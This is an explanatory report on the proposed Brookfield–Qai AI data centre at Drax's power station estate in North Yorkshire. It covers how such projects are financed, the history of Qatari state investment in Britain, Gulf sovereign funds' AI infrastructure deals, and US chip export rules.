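# The Brookfield–Qai joint venture and Qatari state investment in British AI data centres

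## Who the partners are and how an AI data centre is paid for

On 3 November 2026 Drax Group, which runs Britain's largest power station, announced a plan for an AI data centre on the station's estate in North Yorkshire. The money was to come from a joint venture between the asset manager Brookfield and Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's state investment fund. Brookfield put the first phase, of up to 100 megawatts (MW, the unit of power the industry uses to size data centres), at £2.5 billion. That sum was conditional, since the project had no tenant or planning permission and none of the parties had made a final decision to invest.

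### The parties

The Qatari side begins with the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the country's sovereign wealth fund, which Qatar founded in 2005. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often financed by oil and gas income. QIA answers to an economic council chaired by the Amir, Qatar's head of state, according to *Qatar Investment Authority*, a profile by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, a membership body that QIA helped to found. QIA does not publish comprehensive data on its holdings. Reuters' *Qatar sets up wealth fund division for domestic investments* (2026) gives its size as $580 billion, an estimate by the research firm Global SWF.

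Qai is a QIA subsidiary with a mandate to develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad, according to the Qatar Government Communications Office's *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*. Unlike G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, it does not plan to train its own large language models. It will instead assess and sell existing models, according to PYMNTS's *Qatar Launches National AI Firm as Gulf Tech Investments Ramp Up*. In September 2026 QIA moved Qai, along with Qatar Airways and Qatar National Bank, into a new division called Doha Investment, Sergie (2026) reported in *Qatar Investment Authority consolidates domestic portfolio*. The division started with 45 state-owned companies and roughly a third of QIA's assets. Its purpose is to develop Qatar's domestic economy, although Qai also invests in Yorkshire.

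Brookfield Corporation is the parent of Brookfield Asset Management, which is based in New York and invests money for clients including pension plans, endowments, insurers and sovereign wealth funds. Brookfield (2025) put the total at over $1 trillion. When "Brookfield" invests in a data centre, much of the money may therefore belong to clients. Brookfield and its partners plan to invest in the joint venture with Qai through a dedicated fund, the Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund (BAIIF).

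Radiant, Brookfield's UK-headquartered AI infrastructure company, is responsible for designing the data centre at Drax and finding its customers. Radiant is to sign up the first customers before construction begins, according to an investor blog post, Nexithon Technologies' *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection* (2026).

Drax Group, which is listed on the London stock market, owns the site. Its 2.6-gigawatt (GW, or thousands of megawatts) power station burned coal for decades and now burns wood pellets. Analysts call it Britain's biggest emitter of carbon dioxide (Stan, 2026, *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station*). Drax has been expanding into batteries and small gas-fired plants. It expects the combined capacity of these and its other renewable generation, including sites still in development, to exceed that of the power station for the first time. Drax's role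 in the data centre project is to supply the land, integrate the power and seek planning permission.

| Party | Owner | Part in the Drax project |
|---|---|---|
| QIA | State of Qatar | Indirect, through Qai |
| Qai | QIA, through its Doha Investment division | Capital and operating expertise, through the joint venture |
| Brookfield Asset Management | Brookfield Corporation is the parent | Capital and operating expertise, through the joint venture |
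| The joint venture | Qai and Brookfield; Brookfield's side plans to invest through BAIIF | Intended source of the capital |
| Radiant | Brookfield | Design and customers |
| Drax Group | Its shareholders | Land, power and planning |

### What the money buys

An AI data centre is a building that powers and cools a very large number of specialised chips. A developer needs land, a grid connection, the building, a cooling system and the chips. These differ greatly in price, lifespan and how hard they are to get.

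A data centre developer in Britain can usually find land but often has to wait for a grid connection, even with plenty of cash. Nexithon Technologies reports that more than 50 GW of proposed data centres are in the queue for the high-voltage network. Drax already has about 4 GW of grid access on an estate of more than 1,000 acres. The connection and some of the cooling equipment date from the station's coal era and exceed what its present generators need. Bioenergy Insight's *Drax outlines plan to convert coal-era facilities into data centre by 2027* describes the company's aim of putting both to new use. Reusing them mainly saves time. It does little to reduce the largest cost of an AI data centre, which is normally the chips, together with the servers and networking that link them into one machine.

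Brookfield estimates that the first phase will cost £2.5 billion for up to 100 MW, or roughly £25 million per megawatt at full capacity. It expects that the whole campus of more than 1 GW could exceed £20 billion including chips, or about £20 million per megawatt if the campus stops at 1 GW. The first phase would be unlikely to cost more per megawatt than the whole campus if its estimate left out chips, so the £2.5 billion very probably includes them too. Drax and Brookfield gave only totals, so it is harder to know how much of either sum is for the building and how much is for chips.

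Data centres differ in who pays for the chips. In some, the owner buys them and sells computing time. In others, the owner rents out a powered, cooled building and the tenant brings its own chips, so the owner has to raise far less money. Drax and its partners have yet to negotiate their commercial agreements, and a headline total for "investment in the project" could describe either arrangement.

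### Equity, debt and the first tenant

A project of this size is funded with equity and debt. Equity comes from the owners, who keep any remaining profit and are the first to lose money. Debt comes from lenders, who receive interest at an agreed rate and have the first claim on the project's income.

Suppose, to use invented round numbers, that the owners of a £2.5 billion data centre put in £750 million and borrow the other £1.75 billion at 6 per cent, so that interest costs £105 million a year. If the centre earns £200 million a year after running costs, which is 8 per cent of what it cost, the owners keep £95 million, a return of nearly 13 per cent on their own money. If earnings drop by a quarter, to £150 million, the owners' return falls to 6 per cent. If they drop by half, to £100 million, the centre cannot pay its interest. A real loan also has to be repaid, which leaves less room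 for earnings to fall. Borrowing therefore raises the owners' return in good years but also makes default more likely when earnings are poor. The lenders get nothing extra from good years, so they care about how likely bad ones are.

Lenders want to see a signed tenant first because an empty data centre has costs and no income, and a lender who seized one would have to find the customer that the developer had failed to find. The first large customer, whose long contract makes the rest of the financing possible, is called the anchor tenant. If that customer is a rich company and the contract runs for longer than the loan, the lender is in effect relying much more on the customer's promise to pay than on the future price of computing.

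A power project in West Texas called Kilby follows the usual order, with a long-term contract in place before the plant starts generating. The 2.67 GW plant will supply a data centre run by Microsoft. National Grid, the British network company investing in it, has described a 20-year contract for the electricity, with first power due by 2028. In a note carried by Euronext, J.P. Morgan analysts expected the investment to return more than the 9–10 per cent on equity that National Grid's regulated networks should earn, in exchange for slightly higher risk. Investors in a data centre with no tenant would presumably want a much higher return, because they would have no such contract.

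A joint venture is a business that two or more investors own together. It lets them split a cost that none of them wants to bear alone. The venture usually borrows in its own name, so lenders have a claim on the project but not on the owners' other assets. Brookfield and Qai have both agreed to contribute capital and operating expertise to their venture.

The last step before building is the final investment decision, when a party commits to pay for construction. Companies often sign agreements well before it. For example, Drax agreed to pay a fixed annual fee for 15 years to use a battery that the developer Zenobē was to build, but the deal still depended on Zenobē's final investment decision, which The Energyst reported was due within six months. The first phase of the data centre depends on more conditions. Drax's public page on the project, *Enabling the UK's digital future*, lists planning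 approval, regulatory and network approvals, "an acceptable tenant", commercial agreements and a final investment decision by each party.

These conditions also depend on one another. A tenant wants to know when the building will be ready, which depends on planning permission and the grid connection. Lenders want a tenant in place, and owners are reluctant to spend heavily until they know the lenders will fund the project. An equity investor nearly always pays for the design and planning work while all of this is unsettled.

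A sovereign wealth fund is well placed to do so. An ordinary private investment fund has an end date, by which the manager must sell what it holds and return the money to clients. QIA has no end date, and its mandate is to protect and grow Qatar's wealth for future generations, so it can hold a grid connection or a building for thirty years and wait out a decade of poor returns. But its mandate also includes stabilising Qatar's own economy when necessary, which limits how patient it can be. This became relevant in 2026, when the US-Israeli war on Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and Qatar could no longer reliably export the liquefied natural gas that is its main source of income. Warner and Martin (2026) reported in *Qatar’s wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue* that QIA was still investing in October.

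Patience helps an investor much less with chips than with buildings. A building can earn rent for decades, while chips lose their value within years as faster ones arrive that do more work with the same electricity. If, for illustration, £15 million of the £25 million per megawatt goes on chips that last five years and £10 million on a building that lasts twenty-five, the owner has to recover £3 million a year for the chips and £400,000 a year for the building, before interest. An owner who finds a tenant two years late has lost 8% of the building's working life and 40% of the chips'. Waiting for a better market, a long-term investor's great advantage in property, therefore increases the loss on chips. An owner can limit this risk by ordering chips only once a tenant has signed, by matching the length of the contract to the chips' useful life, or by having the tenant buy them.

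### Four kinds of figure

Announcements about AI data centres mix sums of money that differ greatly in firmness.

An ambition is the loosest kind of figure. It is an amount that somebody hopes unspecified investors will put in over some years, and no contract obliges them to do so. Brookfield's global AI infrastructure programme "aims to mobilize up to $100 billion", and Drax likewise describes its £20 billion figure as potential investment. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives a total of more than $100 billion for a single campus in Kentucky, with Brookfield among the partners.

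The Brookfield–Qai venture's $20 billion figure is best described as a fund target, the size a manager sets for a pool of capital before raising all the money from investors. The partners announced the figure without stating how much each had promised or how much would be borrowed.

A commitment is an investor's binding promise to pay, often in instalments as the manager asks for them. The private equity firm KKR and its partners started an AI infrastructure company in June 2026 with more than $10 billion in committed capital, according to Reuters' *KKR launches US$10 billion AI infrastructure company with Nvidia, Vistra* (2026). Bioenergy Insight's *Drax posts record renewable generation* reports that Drax has committed about £500 million to batteries.

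Money is spent once it has left the investor's account and bought something. Spending is the easiest of the four to check because it appears in company accounts, even when the investment goes wrong. For example, Drax has also written £337 million off the value of its Canadian wood pellet business, which it could do only because it had already paid for the plants.

The £2.5 billion for the first phase at Drax is Brookfield's estimate of what the phase would need. It remains an ambition until the parties take their final investment decisions, though a headline such as MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) can make it sound like a commitment. The figure is much more definite than the £20 billion, because the first phase has a site, a size and a target date of early 2028.

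The figures also overlap, so adding them up counts some of the money more than once. The £2.5 billion is part of the £20 billion, the venture with Qai is part of Brookfield's $100 billion programme, and money that clients put into BAIIF may appear again as Brookfield's share of the venture. At the exchange rate that Stan used, the first phase at Drax would cost about $3.4 billion, a sixth of the venture's announced size. The whole campus would cost $26.8 billion, which is more than the entire venture, and the venture also has data centres to build in Qatar. The later phases would therefore need money from other sources.

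## Qatari state money in Britain and its ties to Brookfield, up to 2024

Qatar had large investments in Britain before it had an AI company. Its money came from natural gas, which it began to develop on a large scale in the 1990s. QIA spent heavily on London property, and in 2010 it bought the department store Harrods. A year later Qatari investors and the British developer Delancey bought the athletes' village for the 2012 Olympics. By early 2015 Qatar also had stakes in the Shard, London's tallest building, and in HSBC's headquarters tower, according to Sports Management's *Qatar takes control of London’s Canary Wharf*. Fortune (2015) put Qatar's holding in Barclays at 12 per cent.

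Qatar also bought into energy and utilities. Cebr's *The Economic Contribution of Qatari Investment in the UK* (2025), a consultancy study that Qatar's government commissioned, describes Qatar's investment in South Hook, a Welsh terminal for imported liquefied natural gas. It also covers QIA's investment in Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing small nuclear reactors, and its £500 million investment in the Midlands water company Severn Trent. Reuters listed Heathrow airport among QIA's holdings in December 2024. These investments make a data centre at a power station a less surprising purchase for Qatar.

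### Canary Wharf

QIA's main link with Brookfield in Britain is Canary Wharf, a 128-acre estate of offices, shops and flats in London's former docks. Both had large stakes in it before they became partners. Songbird Estates, a listed company with no other assets, held 69.4 per cent of the estate's owner, Canary Wharf Group. QIA held 28.6 per cent of Songbird, according to PERE's *Brookfield, QIA Canary Wharf deal completes*, and so had an indirect interest of just under 20 per cent in Canary Wharf Group. Brookfield held 22 per cent of Canary Wharf Group directly, Bloomberg reported in Gulf Times.

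In late 2014 the two made a joint bid for the rest. Songbird had already rejected 295p a share, and its board resisted the new offer of 350p because an independent valuation had put the shares at 381p. Newsweek reported that the board gave way in January 2015 while still objecting to the price. It had little choice by then, because Songbird's other big shareholders (the investor Simon Glick, China's sovereign wealth fund and Morgan Stanley's property funds) had backed the bid and its advisers had failed to find a rival buyer. One adviser told The National that the complicated share structure had probably deterred some funds, and that not many people would want to take on Qatar.

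The offer became unconditional on 5 February 2015. It valued Songbird's shares at about £2.6 billion and the business, including debt, at £5.6 billion, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Advises Qatar Investment Authority* (2015), a note by QIA's lawyers. QIA already owned part of Songbird, so the bidders needed only about £1.9 billion to buy out the other shareholders. They bought the shares through a jointly controlled company, and by April they had also bought the remaining shares in Canary Wharf Group. They still owned all of Canary Wharf Group in 2026.

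The investment has gone badly in recent years, though the worst may be over. The figures below come from Canary Wharf Group's *2025 Year End Results Investor Presentation* (2026). Net assets are what would be left for the owners after the group paid its debts, and underlying profit excludes changes in the value of its buildings.

| End of year | Property value | Net assets (adjusted) | Debt as share of property value | Underlying profit before tax |
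|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £8.0bn | £3.7bn | 50.9% | £39.9m |
| 2023 | £6.8bn | £3.1bn | 51.9% | £27.6m |
| 2024 | £6.8bn | £2.9bn | 55.5% | £12.0m |
| 2025 | £6.4bn | £2.9bn | 54.6% | –£8.2m |

City AM's *Canary Wharf* reported that working from home had reduced demand for offices, HSBC had decided to leave, and rising interest rates had pushed down commercial property prices. In 2023 Canary Wharf Group lost £889 million before tax, mostly because valuers marked its buildings down by £1.1 billion. The markdown was a loss on paper, but the group also had interest to pay. Its *Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025) shows an underlying operating profit of £231.5 million and net financing costs of £219.5 million, so nearly all of that profit went to lenders. In September 2024 the rating agency Fitch cut its rating on the group's senior bonds from BB to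 B, further below investment grade.

QIA and Brookfield, the owners of Canary Wharf Group, committed a further £400 million in October 2023 (£300 million for new shares and a £100 million credit facility), according to the group's *Brookfield and QIA invest £400m in long-term commitment to CWG* (2023). The group's net assets still fell by £800 million between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Including the £300 million for new shares, the owners were about £1.1 billion worse off. The 2015 offer implied a value of roughly £3.7 billion for all the group's shares, compared with net assets of £2.9 billion in 2025. This comparison is rough because it ignores any dividends and the accounts exclude some property that QIA and Brookfield own through sister companies. But the shares have probably lost value since 2015, even though the owners added capital.

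Demand has since recovered. The group let 780,000 square feet of offices in 2025, up from 152,000 in 2024, and its office buildings gained £77 million in value. Its total property value fell in 2025 because it sold a residential tower to an affiliate. CoStar's *London's Canary Wharf district rethinks offices to bounce back* reports that 9.7 per cent of the district's office space was on offer in November 2025, down from more than 16 per cent in 2023.

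In mid-2026 Barclays agreed to buy its headquarters from Canary Wharf Group for £750 million, on a 999-year lease, according to The Real Deal's *Barclays drops nearly $1B to buy its London HQ* (2026). The Business Times' *Europe's biggest office sale in four years boosts London's Canary Wharf* (2026) reported that the deal was Europe's biggest office sale in nearly four years and that the group said it would reinvest the proceeds. The group had about £475 million of loans secured on the building at the end of 2024, so it may have much less than the sale price to reinvest.

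### How much of a partnership

When Brookfield and Qai announced their AI venture in December 2025, QIA's chief executive, Mohammed Al-Sowaidi, said in a statement published by Brookfield that it would draw on "the long-term partnership we have with Brookfield". In Britain that partnership was Canary Wharf and a few related holdings. Canary Wharf's parent company also owns two blocks of flats for sale, a hotel business and a later phase of housing on the estate. It has a share in the Braeburn joint venture with Qatari Diar, QIA's property company, at Southbank Place, a £1 billion development in central London. Qatari Diar opened the last building there in June 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Qatari Diar celebrates opening of SEVEN at Southbank Place Development in London* (2026).

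"Long-term" is a fair description of the relationship, since QIA and Brookfield had owned Canary Wharf together for almost eleven years by then and had added money during a slump when they might have tried to sell. But their shared experience in Britain was in owning and developing property. Nothing in these holdings resembles buying chips or selling computing time, which they would need to do well for the AI venture and for a further memorandum between QIA and Brookfield in November 2026.

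Their site at 10 Bank Street is a useful precedent for Drax. The group has finished the basement there for an office building of 832,000 square feet, but does not plan to build the rest until a large tenant has signed. In the meantime it has turned the site into a park with padel courts. It has also prepared the ground for four more office buildings at nearby Wood Wharf and is waiting for tenants there too. The owners can afford to wait because a basement keeps most of its value. They would presumably be just as reluctant to build a data centre without a tenant, whatever total they had announced for it.

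### The £10 billion pledge

In May 2022 Qatar's Amir visited London, and the two governments signed a Strategic Investment Partnership, with QIA representing Qatar. Two UK Government publications from the same day describe the sum differently. In *PM hails £10 billion Qatari ‘vote of confidence’ in the UK*, Boris Johnson's office said the agreement would "see Qatar invest up to £10 billion" over five years. The *Joint Communiqué* (2022), which the two leaders issued together, says only that Qatar was "looking for opportunities to invest around £10bn". The communiqué is the better guide, because the £10 billion was an ambition. Two years later a British minister still called it Qatar's "intention" in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

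AGBI's *Qatar promise may trigger deluge of Gulf investments in UK* pointed out that Abu Dhabi had already pledged £10 billion to Britain, the same amount as Qatar. In 2023 Mansoor Al Mahmoud, then QIA's chief executive, repeated Qatar's pledge to the trade secretary, Kemi Badenoch. TRENDS MENA reported this in dollars under the headline *Qatar Investment Authority to invest $12.4bn in UK economy*, which a reader could easily take to mean new money.

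The sectors Johnson's office named in 2022 were fintech, zero-emission vehicles, life sciences and cyber security. It did not name AI or data centres, although its list was open-ended and the communiqué also mentioned "technology". According to Gulf Times, Al Mahmoud said in 2023 that QIA's recent British investments included fintech, technology and e-commerce.

The Amir returned for a state visit in December 2024. In the UK Government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister and the Amir* (2024), Qatar made an "initial commitment" of £1 billion to a climate technology partnership with Rolls-Royce. The money was for Rolls-Royce's programmes and start-ups in both countries. QIA also agreed to keep pursuing the 2022 partnership and to explore investments in clean energy, technology, life sciences, the creative industries, culture and housing.

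AI came up during the visit as a subject for research. The governments set up a joint commission under Queen Mary University of London and Hamad bin Khalifa University in Qatar to study how the two countries might cooperate. Britain paid for it from a Foreign Office fund, according to the UK Government's *UK and Qatar launch project to boost artificial intelligence collaboration*. Qatar had been more specific with France, where its €10 billion investment partnership covered AI and semiconductors, according to Middle East AI News' *Qatar to invest £1 billion in UK climate tech partnership*. Britain and Qatar came closer to discussing data centres in April 2025, when their foreign ministers named "compute", the processing power that AI runs on, as a potential area for cooperation. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Second Qatar-UK Strategic Dialogue 2025 Joint Communiqué* (2025) gives no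 sum for it.

It is hard to tell how much of the £10 billion Qatar had invested by then. In May 2025 a member of parliament asked what the partnership might do for clean energy. The minister Sarah Jones answered in June, citing the £1 billion climate pledge but giving no total, according to Parallel Parliament's *Clean Energy* (2025). That pledge is weak evidence of the partnership's effect, because Rolls-Royce and the Qatar Foundation, a state-backed non-profit, were already working on a very similar scheme in May 2022, and the leaders welcomed the scheme's progress in the communiqué that announced the partnership. If the £1 billion and the £500 million in Severn Trent both count towards the £10 billion, they make up 15 per cent of it.

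The official estimate of everything Qatar owns in Britain also doesn't establish whether Qatar was investing £2 billion a year. The estimate was "over £40 billion" in May 2022, and the governments gave the same figure in December 2024 and April 2025. Investment at that rate might have raised the estimate, but the figure is imprecise, and losses on older holdings such as Canary Wharf could have offset new purchases.

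### The case for and against

Johnson called the 2022 pledge a vote of confidence in British business and said it would create good jobs across the country. His investment minister, Lord Grimstone, said it would help Britain cut its carbon emissions and improve relations before trade talks with the Gulf states. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, linked the relationship to energy security, as Qatar then supplied 40 per cent of Britain's liquefied natural gas. Jonathan Reynolds, business secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, said the Rolls-Royce deal showed that Britain was "back as a stable place to do business", Holyrood reported. The Lord Mayor of London looked forward to a Gulf trade agreement that could increase trade, then worth £57 billion, by 16 per cent, according to the City of London Corporation.

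The largest numbers on this side came from Cebr, which estimated that Qatari-owned businesses supported 611,171 full-time jobs in 2022, about one in 44 in the country, and paid £3.4 billion in tax. But the study counts a company as Qatari-owned if Qatari investors hold at least 10 per cent of it, and the jobs figure includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where employees spend their wages. Most of these jobs would probably exist under other owners. Harrods already employed shop assistants before Qatar bought it in 2010, and the £2.6 billion offer for Songbird paid its shareholders for towers that were already standing. Cebr's construction figures are a better guide to what Qatari money added. The projects it could find data for generated £5.1 billion of direct revenue between 2014 and 2022, or less than £600 million a year. By this measure, Drax would be more valuable to Britain than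 most of Qatar's earlier investments, if the partners build it.

The main objection was to Qatar's human rights record. Keir Starmer raised it as leader of the opposition, when he said he would not attend the 2022 World Cup there. Two years later, as prime minister, he welcomed the Amir to Downing Street, and his spokesman said Britain would always raise its concerns with partners like Qatar, according to The Independent. Parliament's International Trade Committee had also raised human rights in a report on the proposed Gulf trade deal, according to DIGIT.

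Others questioned the motives on both sides. Middle East Eye's *Qatar's £1bn green investment in UK hedges Doha's bets and boosts Starmer* presented the climate deal as a way for Qatar to reduce its dependence on gas and as a political success for a prime minister who needed investment. The deal could still be good for Britain if both were true. Kwarteng's point about energy is harder to reconcile with that, because a country that relies on Qatar for both fuel and capital could lose some of each in the same crisis. None of these critics was mainly concerned with who would control the assets, which is what Britain's foreign investment screening law covers.

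## Gulf state funds move into AI data centres, 2024 to 2026

Qatar came late to AI data centres. When it launched Qai in December 2025, Abu Dhabi had been buying into AI companies and data centres abroad for more than a year, Saudi Arabia had a national AI company, and Kuwait had backed Brookfield's AI fund. By late 2026 the three states had completed one very large purchase, begun several construction projects and announced many more deals and projects.

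### Abu Dhabi buys abroad

Abu Dhabi, the oil-rich capital of the United Arab Emirates, invests in AI mainly through MGX, which it created in 2024. MGX's backers are Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and the AI company G42. In September 2024 MGX joined Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock in a partnership that aimed to raise $30 billion in equity and reach a total of $100 billion with borrowing. In January 2025 it became one of the first equity investors in Stargate, a project led by OpenAI and SoftBank that aimed to spend $500 billion on American data centres.

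In July 2026 the members of the partnership with BlackRock, together with MGX, completed their purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, from Macquarie Asset Management and other investors. The deal valued Aligned at $40 billion, and the buyers committed another $5 billion to it, according to Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*. The $40 billion is an enterprise value, which includes the company's debt, so the buyers will have paid less than that in cash. That cash went to the previous owners for an existing business, much as the Songbird offer at Canary Wharf paid for finished towers. The $5 billion is probably a better guide to how much new building the deal will finance.

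In France, MGX is starting from an empty site. The French and Emirati governments announced an AI campus of up to 1 GW in February 2025, with an investment of €30 billion to €50 billion. That May, MGX set up a joint venture for a campus near Paris with Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral and Bpifrance, France's state investment bank. They aimed to open it in 2028, the same year as the first phase at Drax. The two projects are similar in size, but the French one has an obvious first customer in Mistral, one of its owners, while Radiant has to find one for Drax.

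At home, state-backed companies are building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a target capacity of 5 GW, about five times that of the one planned at Drax. They kept working through the war with Iran and took measures to protect staff at its height, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

MGX now invests outside money as well as Abu Dhabi's. By June 2026 it had raised nearly $50 billion for an AI fund and had begun investing it in AI developers, chips and data centres, Dina (2026) reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. MGX had previously planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, so the fund would last about five years at that rate. The investors include global pension funds and other sovereign wealth funds in the region, according to Bu Shuqing in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*,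 a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting. MGX's deals, like Brookfield's, may therefore use foreign pension savings.

Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM, later reported more than $100 billion of AI capital. Dina's *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (2026) pointed out that a single fund accounted for half of the money, and that ADGM had described it as both held and deployed. The figure therefore mixes money investors have promised with money that has been spent.

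### Saudi Arabia builds at home

Saudi Arabia has focused more on building at home. Its Public Investment Fund (PIF), which has about $900 billion, created the AI company Humain in May 2025. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity in the kingdom by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The 2034 target is about 13 times the capacity of all Saudi data centres in early 2026, which official figures put at 467 MW, up from 68 MW in 2021.

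The project most like Drax is at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus there. The first phase at Drax is also 100 MW, and the full campus is about the same size as Oxagon's. In October the computing company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement to be Oxagon's anchor customer and take up to 50 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

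The owners started building before they announced an anchor customer, although lenders prefer the reverse order. A state fund can do this because it can pay for the early work itself. But Nebius has only a preliminary agreement, for half of the first phase, and it rents computing power to other companies, so the project still depends on demand from those companies.

Humain is also seeking a builder for a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. Brookfield's estimate for the first phase at Drax comes to about $34 million per megawatt. Differences in construction costs between Riyadh and Yorkshire could hardly explain so large a gap. A building contract would normally leave out the chips, so the gap is further evidence that Brookfield's £2.5 billion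 includes them.

Humain's plans for chips are smaller than its plans for buildings. In October it expanded a deal with Nvidia by 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A month earlier it had chosen an infrastructure contractor for a 6 GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contractor is joining while the design is still in progress, so the choice commits Humain to much less than 6 GW of construction.

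### Kuwait and the record by late 2026

Kuwait has mostly joined ventures run by others. The Kuwait Investment Authority, its sovereign wealth fund, is a partner in KKR's new AI infrastructure company, Helix Digital Infrastructure, along with Nvidia and the American power producer Vistra. Adam Selipsky, who used to run Amazon's cloud business, leads Helix, according to The Middle East Observer's *Kuwait Joins Global Race to Finance AI Infrastructure* (2026). The partners together have committed more than $10 billion, according to TradeArabia's *Kuwait fund joins NVIDIA, KKR and Vistra* (2026), so the total is only an upper limit on Kuwait's share.

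| Project | Sum or size | Type of figure | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, US (MGX and partners) | $40bn, including debt | Completed purchase | Existing business |
| Further money for Aligned | $5bn | Commitment | Announced July 2026 |
| Campus near Paris (MGX and partners) | €30bn–€50bn | Ambition | Opening planned for 2028 |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | Ambition | Under construction |
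| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia (Humain, DataVolt) | 1.5 GW | Ambition | First 100 MW under construction |
| Riyadh (Humain) | $1bn for 100 MW | Estimated contract | Out to tender |
| Helix (Kuwait and partners) | Over $10bn | Commitment | Company launched June 2026 |
| Drax, first phase | £2.5bn for up to 100 MW | Ambition | No tenant or planning permission |

Of the new data centres in the table, only the Abu Dhabi campus and Oxagon were clearly under construction, and at Oxagon the work covered 100 MW of the planned 1.5 GW. The first phase at Drax is at an earlier stage than Oxagon's and has a similar headline.

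### What each side wants

A Gulf state that expects demand for its oil and gas to fall needs other sources of income. This is the oldest motive for these investments, and AI has recently paid very well. Anthropic's stock market debut helped give MGX a gain of about $20 billion, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). But that gain came from shares in an AI developer. Data centres earn lower returns more slowly, and a fund that wanted only exposure to AI could buy shares instead.

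Cheap energy is a reason to build in the Gulf. Rajit Nanda, chief executive of DataVolt, a developer of Saudi data centres, expects Saudi Arabia to become one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, much as it exports oil now. He cites the country's energy, connectivity and geography in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). Nanda has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the reasoning is sound because a data centre's output is easier to send abroad than electricity. The same reasoning counts against building in Britain, where industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world. Gulf funds must have other reasons for investing there, such as being close to European customers, spreading their risks, and owning assets beyond the range of Iranian missiles.

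Gulf states' access to American chips also depends on politics. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, toured the Gulf in the summer of 2026, and Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) took the tour as a sign that Washington now valued the region as a partner in AI infrastructure as well as for oil and military bases. When the US government eased restrictions on chip exports to the UAE in July 2026, its published reasons included the UAE's help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Investing in American data centres thus helped Abu Dhabi get chips for use at home. A data centre in Yorkshire would do much less for Qatar in Washington, though it may earn some goodwill in London.

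Developers mainly want equity, because few investors can commit several hundred million dollars before a tenant has signed. *EQT seeks joint AI and data centre deals* (Khan, 2026) reports that EQT, one of Europe's largest private investment firms, was pursuing such deals with Saudi and Emirati funds on the day Drax announced its project. A state partner can also help a developer find land, power and customers in the partner's country.

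Humain plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said it will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said in Hancock's report. No comparable condition has been made public at Drax, where Qatari money is meant to go into a British site.

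### Where the chips are and who owns them

Most AI data centres depend on chips that American companies design, and the US government restricts who may buy the best ones. Those restrictions do not apply to a data centre in Yorkshire just because it has a Qatari owner, so a Qatari stake should not make it harder to equip.

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, which sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups. Group D:5 consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. D:4 covers countries where BIS worries about missile technology. A:5 is a list of close partners. The two tests that BIS enforced in July 2026 appear in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

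- **Destination.** An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6.
- **Owner.** An exporter needs a licence to supply a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever in the world the chips are going.

Britain is in A:5 and in none of the three D groups, so chips for Drax do not need a licence under the first test. Qatar is a major buyer of American weapons and is not under an embargo, so Qai's ownership does not create a licence requirement under the second. But Qatar has been in D:4, so the same company would need a licence to install the same chips in Doha.

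The owner test has been stable since November 2023. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it applies to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a further rule from November 2026, kept the test limited to those places.

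*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have made US licensing requirements for chips much wider. It would have required licences worldwide and exempted only a short list of allies. The exemption depended on where a buyer's parent company was based as well as where the chips were going, so a Qatari-controlled company in Britain might have needed permission. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. An investor planning to buy several generations of chips over 25 years has to allow for the possibility that a later government will introduce a similar rule.

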